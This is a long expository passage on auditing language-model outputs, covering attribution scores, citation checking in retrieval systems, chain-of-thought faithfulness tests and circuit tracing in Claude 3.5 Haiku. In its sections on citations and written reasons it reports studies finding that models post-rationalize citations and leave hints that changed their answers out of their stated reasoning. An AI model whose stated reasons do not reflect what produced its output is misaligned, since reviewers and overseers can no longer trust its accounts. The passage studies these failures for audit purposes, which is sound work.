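For a document of this length, software estimates Shapley values from a sample of the combinations instead of calculating them exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes integrated gradients as requiring too much computation to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out, partly by replacing the model with a smaller one, but reports that smaller stand-ins gave scores less faithful to the original model's. A company that cannot examine its supplier's model directly therefore gets only a rough answer by examining a small public one.

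### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, two papers cast doubt on using the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens as attribution scores. Many researchers had used them this way because the model already produces them and a coloured picture of them is easy to read. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarises the findings. Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance and that one could often change them a great deal without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that the weights had some value for predicting the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predicted it better.

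Later work suggests that attention weights do contain the information, but that a plain average is not a reliable way to extract it. In the ContextCite experiments, averaged attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on one model and badly on another. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry instead learned how much to rely on each attention head. They deleted random parts of 2,000 training prompts, 32 times each, and fitted a coefficient for each head to the effects. The training took about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards their method, AT2, scored a new prompt in less than half the time of a single run, and did about as well as a formula fitted separately to each prompt. AT2 needs access to the model's internal values. It also settles the old dispute over attention weights, which are useful only after someone has checked them against the effects of deletion.

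*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that rankings of tokens by average attention can change when the model changes. The experiment compared pairs of neighbouring tokens in ten sentences across ten versions of a model, and counted a pair as unstable if their order in the ranking flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. It found that 88% of pairs were unstable when the versions differed by random noise in the parameters, and 14.5% when they differed by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the more realistic case because it changes the parameters far less.

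### Choosing what to put in place of the words

Every score comes from comparing the real prompt with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the score. In the neuron example, integrated gradients gave "admitted" 0.5 with a baseline that contained neither word. If the baseline keeps "hospital" and lacks only "admitted", then "admitted" gets 1 and "hospital" gets 0. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the report with an empty page and the second compares it with a report that mentions a hospital for some other reason.

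Removal methods have the same baseline problem, even if their descriptions don't use that word, because there is no single right way to remove a phrase from a report. ContextCite deletes a sentence, AT2 leaves it in the prompt but stops the model from attending to it, and SPEX replaces words with a mask marker.

The altered prompt may also be unlike the training data. The version of the hospital report with B alone would contain a fragment such as "Woman, 71, for a planned procedure", and a strange probability from this version might reflect the broken sentence more than the missing admission. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes, and the model must have been trained on changes of that kind.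 By this definition, gradient methods fail because they measure sensitivity to changes far smaller than those people care about, and deletion methods fail because they use inputs unlike the training data.

The remedy in that paper is to train the model on masked text, which a company that rents a finished model can't do. The company can instead replace a phrase with another natural one, such as changing "for a planned procedure" to "after a fall", but this tests a somewhat different question.

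### Whether the scores depend on the model

Highlighted words can look sensible even when they have nothing to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed checking for this by replacing the trained parameters with random ones and recalculating the scores. For a function such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of parameters, so changing them changes the explanation. If a method gives much the same scores for the randomised network as for the trained one, those scores cannot reflect what the network learned. A related test trains a copy of the model on shuffled labels. If a copy of the labeller were trained on random "serious" and "not serious" tags, its highlights should differ from those of the real one.

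According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that two methods for explaining image classifiers, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced explanations that did not depend on the classifier's parameters or training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that this result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed the sanity check when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. In the image experiments of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), randomising the parameters changed the explanations from every method that left the gradients unmodified.

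A failed check may therefore reflect the test images as well as the method. A pass is also weak evidence that the method works, because it shows only that the scores depend on the model's parameters. Such scores can still rank the wrong phrase highest.

### What tests on language models have found

Unlike an image classifier, a language model adds each token it writes to its input for the next, which complicates attribution. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to a small model's short answers to 120 questions. On average, the question received 25% of the total score, the words the model had already written received 29%, and the markers that structure a chat, which carry no content, received 36%.

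This matters if the labeller writes out its reasoning before the label. The label will then seem to depend heavily on the reasoning, and an auditor might conclude that the report hardly mattered, even though the reasoning came from it. To measure the report's influence, she has to hold the model's own words fixed and score only the prompt. When Nguyen did this, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

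*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead traces influence from the prompt through the model's own text to the answer. This improved the scores in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average.

Smaller choices, such as how the output token is scored, also affect the results. Nguyen scored the same token in the same answer by its probability, by the logarithm of that probability, and by the raw score from which the model computes it. The resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens had correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An auditor who reads that "admitted" ranked first should therefore check which quantity the software used, which is often set by default.

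Completeness also failed. Nguyen's model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Many large models now have this design. Moving from the baseline to the input can switch a token abruptly from one sub-network to another, and the gradients don't capture the jump. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores typically differed from the change in output it should equal by 47% of that change, and with 50 steps by 121%. The scores were still fairly useful for ranking tokens. For 91% of the targets, deleting tokens in the order of their scores had more effect than deleting them in random order.

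In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer method by removing tokens, and it beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that two common measures can rate a method higher merely because the scores it assigns leave more of the input in place during the test.

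An auditor who runs three methods may not be able to trust the phrases on which they agree. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested methods that scored features inside a language model, rather than words in its prompt, and found that agreement among the methods did not track agreement with the effects of changing those features directly. I expect the same risk with words, because methods that share a baseline or rely on the same gradients can share an error.

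### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) showed that some of this unreliability has a mathematical cause. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete, in the sense above, and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

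An example with one input shows the core of the argument. Two risk models use only the patient's age. Both give a probability of 0.1 at the baseline age of 40 and 0.4 at 71, so completeness requires the same score for age, 0.3, in both. But in one model the probability is still rising at 71, while in the other it peaked at 65 and is falling. The score therefore doesn't show whether a patient of 72 would get a higher or lower probability than one of 71. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

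The theorem states the result in terms of a test that uses the score to choose between two claims about the model near the given input, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity and specificity are the test's rates of correct decisions when one claim or the other is true, each taken for the least favourable model:

> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no test based on the score alone can do better in this worst case.

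Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the input can vary over a range around its actual value and that the baseline reaches outside that range. They work with continuous inputs and say the proof carries over to discrete ones with more than a few values. They also assume that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

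Training may produce models that behave better than the worst case an adversary could construct, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. None of the experiments used text, so it is still unclear how much the theorem matters in practice for language models.

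The theorem also does not apply to LIME, to leave-one-out, whose scores need not add up to a particular total, or to plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes. In the experiments, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did so on images. For a linear model such as the pencil-and-paper risk score, all the methods give the right answer. The theorem does not apply to integrated gradients on Nguyen's model, but only because completeness failed there, which is itself a fault.

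The proof needs inputs with more than two values, and a phrase can only be present or absent, but a similar ambiguity still appears. Suppose a second labeller gives the hospital report the same probabilities as the first, 0.1 with neither phrase and 0.3 with both, but gives it 0.99 with A alone and 0.29 with B alone. The Shapley values are again +0.45 for A and −0.25 for B. Deleting A lowered the original labeller's probability from 0.3 to 0.1, but would lower the second labeller's only from 0.3 to 0.29. An auditor who had only the Shapley values could not tell which labeller they came from.

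### Asking about one change at a time

She could find out by deleting A and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend essentially this approach, in which one defines the question precisely and then queries the model until the answer is clear. This can take many runs when the question covers many possible changes. In their example, a check for whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten pixels needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of the cases where it does, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change.

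An auditor with a particular passage in mind needs far fewer runs. To test the last sentence of the 71-year-old's report, she can replace "Home now and feels fine" with "Home now and still in pain", change nothing else, and compare the label probabilities. If the probability of "serious" rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the label depended on how the patient felt, although the law ties it to her hospital admission. Testing five natural wordings of each version takes ten runs and helps ensure that the result isn't due to one particular phrasing. The auditor doesn't need the model's parameters or a theory of attention. For a retrieved manual, she might first use ContextCite to find the few sentences worth altering.

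## Checking the model's citations and stated reasons

Few people who review the labeller's work will rerun it with altered words. Most will only see what the model wrote. A company that wants checkable labels can ask the model for more than one word, and the output for the 71-year-old's report might then be:

> Serious. "Fell on Thursday, admitted to hospital overnight." Under section 4 of the safety manual, a hospital admission makes a case serious.

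A reviewer can compare the quotation with the report, look up section 4 and judge the reason. But the model generated this text in the same way as the label, so none of it is a record of the calculation behind that label.

### From the safety manual to a citation

To prepare for retrieval, software cuts the company's documents into passages, called chunks, and indexes them for searching before the labeller receives any report. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, which checked models' explanations against clinical studies, used chunks of 1,400 characters and overlapped neighbouring chunks by 200 characters to avoid losing claims at the boundaries. An overlap of that size can keep a sentence whole, but it may not keep a rule together with its exception. If the manual has the rule on hospital admissions at the top of a page and the exception for planned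 procedures at the bottom, the two may end up in different chunks.

The software then searches the index for chunks that match the report. Many systems use BM25, a formula that scores a chunk by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 can miss a rule about hospital admission if the patient writes "they kept me in", because the two share no useful words. Other systems compare embeddings, here lists of numbers that represent whole passages, and can match different words with similar meanings. Either kind of search may rank an outdated edition of the manual as highly as the current one, because the two are nearly identical. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in law, where a passage that resembles the question may come from the wrong period or jurisdiction.

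Only the highest-ranked chunks, commonly five, go into the prompt, so a rule ranked sixth would not reach the model. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model trained on far more text about a general rule than about a special case may apply the general rule even when the retrieved passage covers the special case. The labeller could therefore receive the exception for planned procedures and still label every admission "serious".

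*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of producing citations. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, means combining a model with retrieval.) Some systems finish writing an answer before searching for a source to support it, so the citation cannot reflect how the model produced the answer. Other systems have the model write citations together with the answer, as in the labeller's output. These citations may reflect what the model used, but this isn't guaranteed.

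### Whether the source exists and supports the claim

The simplest test of a citation is whether its source exists, and the studies that Elsa reportedly invented fail it. Software can run this test by looking up each reference, or by rejecting any citation that doesn't match a retrieved passage, so most citations should pass when a tool uses retrieval. The legal publisher LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool. That could be true of the links even if a linked case is real but doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

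Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in 2024. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, and put the questions to three commercial tools with retrieval and to GPT-4. They read the answers themselves and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on about a third, nearly twice as often as the other two. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, so retrieval probably helped.

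Two of the errors would be hard to notice without opening the source. Westlaw's tool attributed a statement to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied a legal standard from a case that had supported its answer until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but it tested tools from 2024, so its error rates are weak evidence about current products. Magesh and colleagues also designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so the tools may have done better on a lawyer's ordinary queries. The study is stronger evidence that a supplier's claim about citations needs an independent test that includes reading the sources.

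Medical references have the same weakness. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study, tested whether language models cited sources that supported the medical statements in their answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. The article adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the decision, for example because it concerns a different population or is out of date. An old edition of the safety manual would be inadequate for the second reason.

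A source may also support a claim only in part. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, two reviewers independently graded each source as fully supporting, partly supporting or not supporting the claims attached to it. A source that covered only the broader topic counted as partial support. The reviewers judged websites by what was online on the day they looked, which may differ from what the model retrieved. A drug company can avoid this problem by storing each label with the exact passage that went into the labeller's prompt.

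### Whether the model used the source

A citation can pass both tests even if the source had no effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues describe a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its parameters and then attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, and the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

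Once a reviewer has opened the source and found the claim there, what caused the model's output hardly matters for that claim. The cause matters when the company changes the manual. If the labeller's decisions come from its training and it merely attaches section 4 to them, a new section 4 will change the citation's text but not the labels, and everything a reviewer sees will still look like compliance with the manual.

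Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by taking short statements from a model's cited answers, typically two to four tokens long, appending them to other passages, and asking the same questions again. The model was Command R+, which its developer had trained to answer from documents, and the questions were real user queries that Wikipedia can answer. The model cited the altered passage for the same statement in 57% of cases when it had originally rated that passage relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was random. These percentages exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the original statement did not reappear in the new answer.

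Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

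The control measures how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway:

> effect of the planted words = citation rate with the words − citation rate without them

For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the second rate is always zero because removing the words restores the original prompt. The effect was 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percentage points on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9 on questions based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, although their combined counts for the three sets (145 of 1,123) are closer to one in eight.

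The control, which leaves out the planted words, matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages every time, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected them for having been cited. With the planted words, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time, counting a citation anywhere in the new answer. Attributing those citations to the planted words would be a mistake. Wallat and colleagues tried to match each citation to its statement, so this mistake may not explain their 55%, but they ran no such control.

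Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. On most question sets, the agents' rates were within a few points of the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse overall. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so a small improvement is possible but a large one is unlikely. This makes sense because the training didn't reward citations.

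Neither study measures what share of all citations are unfaithful. If planting four words moves a citation, the model probably chose that citation by matching wording, but its answer may still have come from the original passage. The test can also miss post-rationalization, since a model that answers from its parameters may keep citing the right passage. The studies' rates are not directly comparable because they used different models and counted differently.

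Changing the source is a more direct test for the labeller. Wallat and colleagues suggest that altering the relevant information in a cited document should change the statement or the process behind it. The company could make a test copy of the manual in which only stays of three nights or more count as hospital admissions, then run the 71-year-old's report again. If the output is still "serious, under section 4", the text of section 4 did not determine the label. For a long manual, a method such as ContextCite can help identify which sentences to alter.

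### The reasons a model writes

The last sentence of the labeller's output looks like an explanation. Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) argue in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* that if an agency gave a regulatory decision to a single language model and asked for its reasons, it would remain unclear whether those reasons had determined the decision or were an attempt to support it afterwards. An agency with a legal duty to give reasons would have the same doubt about any reasons it copied from the model.

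A reason written after the label cannot have influenced it, and in the example output the label comes first. The company can ask the model to write the reason first. The reason could then affect the label, but the model may still arrive at the label without using it.

Written reasoning that comes before an answer is called a chain of thought. Researchers cannot easily compare it with the model's internal mechanisms, so they look for inconsistent behaviour instead, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. One way is to plant a hint. Someone runs the labeller on a report, then runs it again with an added line, such as "The sales team thinks this case is minor". If the label changes from "serious" to "not serious", the line very probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Over many prompts:

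> faithfulness rate = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one variant, the correct option in the worked examples was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When these hints pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the hints. The study tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are now obsolete.

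*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested newer models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. It gave them six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. An inspector should not assume that a long, careful-looking explanation is complete.

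Results for reasoning models vary with the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study that found them substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but that study used only one kind of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Lie to Me* also cites a study that found that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because their reasoning leaves out key factors, and that this varied sharply between model families. The company therefore can't apply one model's faithfulness rate to another.

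It also matters which text the reviewer gets. Reasoning models often produce text called thinking before a final answer, which may contain a shorter explanation. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the thinking may be more faithful than the final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same divergence in models with published parameters. If the labeller's supplier provides the thinking, the company has good reason to store it.

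The research organisation METR objected in 2025 that such hint tests make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow "the answer is probably B" without writing anything down. It cannot do a long calculation that way, because it has a fixed number of layers for each token and must write out intermediate results to build on them. When METR used hints that were hard to apply, the models nearly always wrote out the steps. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* therefore argues that a chain of thought can reveal a lot when the task is too hard to do without one.

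The objection is convincing for hard tasks, but it gives little reassurance about the labeller, whose task is easy. A capable model probably needs no written reasoning to decide whether a three-sentence report mentions a hospital admission. The objection is stronger for a model that works through a hundred pages of case notes to judge whether a drug caused an injury. Even there, an easily used cue, such as a doctor's confident opinion on the first page, could affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

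The company can test how much its labeller depends on its written reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes an early study of Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. For the 71-year-old's report, a tester could change a step to "The patient was not admitted" and let the model continue. If the label stays "serious", either the model did not rely on that step or it used the report to correct the mistake. Wallat and colleagues note earlier findings that models rely heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and merely add it afterwards for others.

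The company can also test the labeller without planting text, by asking "Is this case serious?" and, in a separate run, "Is this case non-serious?" If the labeller answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* treats such contradictions as one sign of unfaithful reasoning, and reports that models trained to think before answering are generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

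Hofweber and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by using several models to make regulations instead of one. Each model would represent the preferences of a different group, and a published rule would combine those preferences into a recommendation. Nobody has yet built such a system for regulation. The rule would be easy to explain, but people would still have to check whether each model represented its group correctly.

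The labeller's work could be divided in a similar way. The model could fill in a form (died, admitted to hospital, lasting disability, and so on) with a quotation for each entry, and a few lines of ordinary code could apply the legal definition. We would then know exactly why the entries on the form led to the label. According to *Lie to Me*, translating a problem into symbols in this way avoids the faithfulness problem for structured tasks, but does not work for open-ended reasoning that can't be translated. Most of the definition of "serious" fits on a form, although the question of whether an event endangered the patient's life may not. The model could also fill in the form wrongly, so somebody would still have to compare the entries with the report.

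### Checking a quoted sentence against the report

A reader can compare a quotation with the report without knowing why the model chose the label. Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tried this on a task much like the labeller's. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear". They gave only a label in one condition and added a word-for-word quotation from the abstract in the other. Each model did each task three times.

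Software checked whether the quotation appeared verbatim in the abstract, ignoring differences in spacing. All three models were then shown only the label and the quotation, and each judged whether the quotation supported the label.

| Model | Runs with an exact quotation | Runs with an exact quotation and a correct label | Predictions judged to have support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 73.8–78.8% |
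| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.2% | 86.2% | 48.0–59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.2% | 70.8% | 67.2–73.5% |

The ranges show how much the result depended on the judge. Gemini gave the most correct labels with exact quotations, but the judges were least likely to find that its quotations supported its labels. Many of its correct labels must therefore have come with a sentence that was in the source but did not justify the label. Its quotations also varied more between runs than the other models' did, although its labels were fairly stable. If a model gives the same label three times but quotes different sentences, the quotations are poor evidence of what caused the label.

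Asking for a quotation can also change the labels. Claude's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.5%, a statistically significant drop, while the other two models showed no significant change. All three abstained more often. A company that adds quotations to its labeller should therefore retest it.

Keeping only the predictions that a judge model accepted usually improved the quality of the remaining labels, most of all for Claude. People would need to review the rejected predictions, at least four in ten for Gemini. This could still save time if most reports are simple, but the company would also have to measure the judge's errors.

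If the model labels the 71-year-old's report "serious", the reviewer can confirm the label in seconds by finding "admitted to hospital overnight" in the report and comparing it with the legal definition. The admission is enough to make the case serious, even if the model based the label on the patient's age. But the check doesn't show her how the model will label the next report, where relying on age could produce a wrong label.

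The check is much weaker when the label is "not serious". Suppose the output were:

> Not serious. "Home now and feels fine."

The quotation is exact, and a judge who saw only these two lines might well accept it, but the label is wrong because the report also mentions the admission. One sentence can establish that a case is serious, but ruling that out requires checking the whole report for a death, admission or disability. Windisch and colleagues met a similar difficulty when two people labelled the trials. The two disagreed on nine trials, and in seven of those the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease while the full text also listed patients with localised disease as eligible.

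To find the serious cases the labeller missed, someone has to read reports from the slow queue in full, without relying on the sentence the model selected.

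## Tracing the computation inside the model

An auditor who has the labeller's parameters can look for the cause of a label in the numbers it calculates between the prompt and the output, instead of relying on the reasons it writes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability change those numbers to see which ones affect the output. They also try to translate the numbers into concepts that people recognise, which is harder because superposition spreads each concept over many neurons.

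### Swapping internal states between two reports

Activation patching copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. The auditor starts with two prompts that differ in one respect and produce different outputs, such as the 71-year-old's report with "admitted to hospital overnight" and a copy with "stayed at home overnight". Suppose the labeller gives "serious" a probability of 0.9 for the hospital report and 0.1 for the home report. The auditor saves every intermediate number from the hospital run. She then runs the home report, replaces the list of numbers for "home" at one layer with the saved list for "hospital", and lets the later layers continue from there.

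> share restored = [f(patched run) − f(home run)] ÷ [f(hospital run) − f(home run)]

If the patched run gives 0.7, the share is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%, so swapping that one list restored most of the difference between the two reports. Repeating the swap for each of 40 tokens at each of 80 layers takes 3,200 runs and maps where the decisive information was. In early layers it will probably be at "hospital", and in late layers at the last token, from which the model calculates the label.

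The reverse swap can give a different result. Copying the "home" list into the hospital run may barely lower the probability if the list for "admitted" also carries the same information to the end of the prompt. In that case, the "hospital" list is sufficient for the label but not necessary.

Patching also locates the information without identifying it. The swapped list might represent a hospital admission, a medical emergency or just the word "hospital", and all three could produce the same map.

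### Splitting internal states into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a list of internal numbers as a sum of a few features, in the hope that people can name each one. In its basic form it works like this:

> aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)
>
> x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …
>
> loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

x is the original list, x̂ is the reconstruction, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is that feature's direction, a list as long as x. Training adjusts w, b and d to make the loss small. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, so the autoencoder leaves most of them at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

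The penalty also distorts the strengths of the features that remain. If a list contains a single feature at strength 1, and λ is 0.2, the loss is (1 − a)² + 0.2a, which is smallest when the autoencoder gives the feature a strength of a = 0.9, a tenth too low. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different design because of such side effects.

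Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. They name each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active. If a feature is active on "kept in overnight", "transferred to the ward" and "discharged on Monday", they might call it "hospital stay". The auditor could then set that feature to zero inside the labeller and see whether "serious" becomes less likely.

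### Connecting the features in a graph

An autoencoder gives the features at one layer but doesn't show how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that Anthropic developed for this. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's feed-forward networks. Each of its features reads the numbers at one layer and helps predict what the feed-forward networks add at that layer and all later ones. The loss again combines an error and a penalty:

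> loss = squared prediction error, summed over layers + λ × sum over features of tanh(c × output size × activation)

Output size is the overall size of a feature's output weights, and c is a constant. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features.

Putting these features in place of the feed-forward networks gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues make a local version. It takes its attention weights from the original model's run and holds them fixed, and at each layer it adds back whatever the features got wrong. For that one prompt, its output then matches the original model's exactly. With the attention weights and the rescaling factor fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up:

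> effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

In an attribution graph, the features are points and these effects are arrows, leading from the words of the prompt to one output token. The corrections appear as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential points, typically nine in ten, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and researchers sort the important features into groups by hand.

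The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change the features in the original model and compare the results with what the graph predicts.

### A diagnosis traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. The study used a transcoder with 30 million features.

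In the medical example, the prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

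Although the word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found active features that respond to the word, to symptoms of the illness or to discussions of it, and grouped them together. In the graph, features for the patient's condition feed into this group. Pregnancy contributes by far the most, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. The preeclampsia group activates features for further symptoms, including the two likely answers. A separate group represents disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which could also explain the pain.

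Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for the associated symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the runner-up diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the first answer. General damage to the model might also have changed the answer, but it would be less likely to produce a sensible question about that diagnosis.

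The same kind of intervention can replace one concept with another. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento". This method is a form of activation patching that changes named features instead of whole lists of activations.

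Lindsey and colleagues call the preeclampsia example a single, brief case study with textbook symptoms. In a harder case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) both contributed to this answer, but his symptoms fed clearly into the first set and only weakly into the second. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. Across their medical examples, they found many heuristics working in parallel, some less clinically sound than others.

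Their work on invented answers is closer to the complaints about Elsa. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A model may therefore invent a reference because it recognises a name but has too little information about the person's work. Nobody has shown that Elsa's reported errors arose this way.

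### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature was active on option B, but not how the model had singled out 1945 as the correct year. This omission matters especially for the labeller, because a prompt that offers the options "serious" and "not serious" might well produce a graph that also leaves out how the model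 chose between them.

Error nodes, which represent the computation a transcoder fails to reconstruct, are another gap. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. When a request was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the model's refusal back to its source. Patients' reports also contain abbreviations and typing errors, though usually fewer.

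The graphs also show only active features by default, but a label can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. Suppose the phrase "for a planned procedure" keeps a "serious outcome" feature from becoming active. The graph for the resulting "not serious" label would omit that feature unless the auditor already suspected it and added it. The best way Ameisen and colleagues have found to identify such features is to compare two reports, one with the phrase and one without.

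Even when the replacement model gives the right output, it may not use the same mechanism as the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In another test, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The graph is therefore useful for choosing which experiments to run, but it does not replace them.

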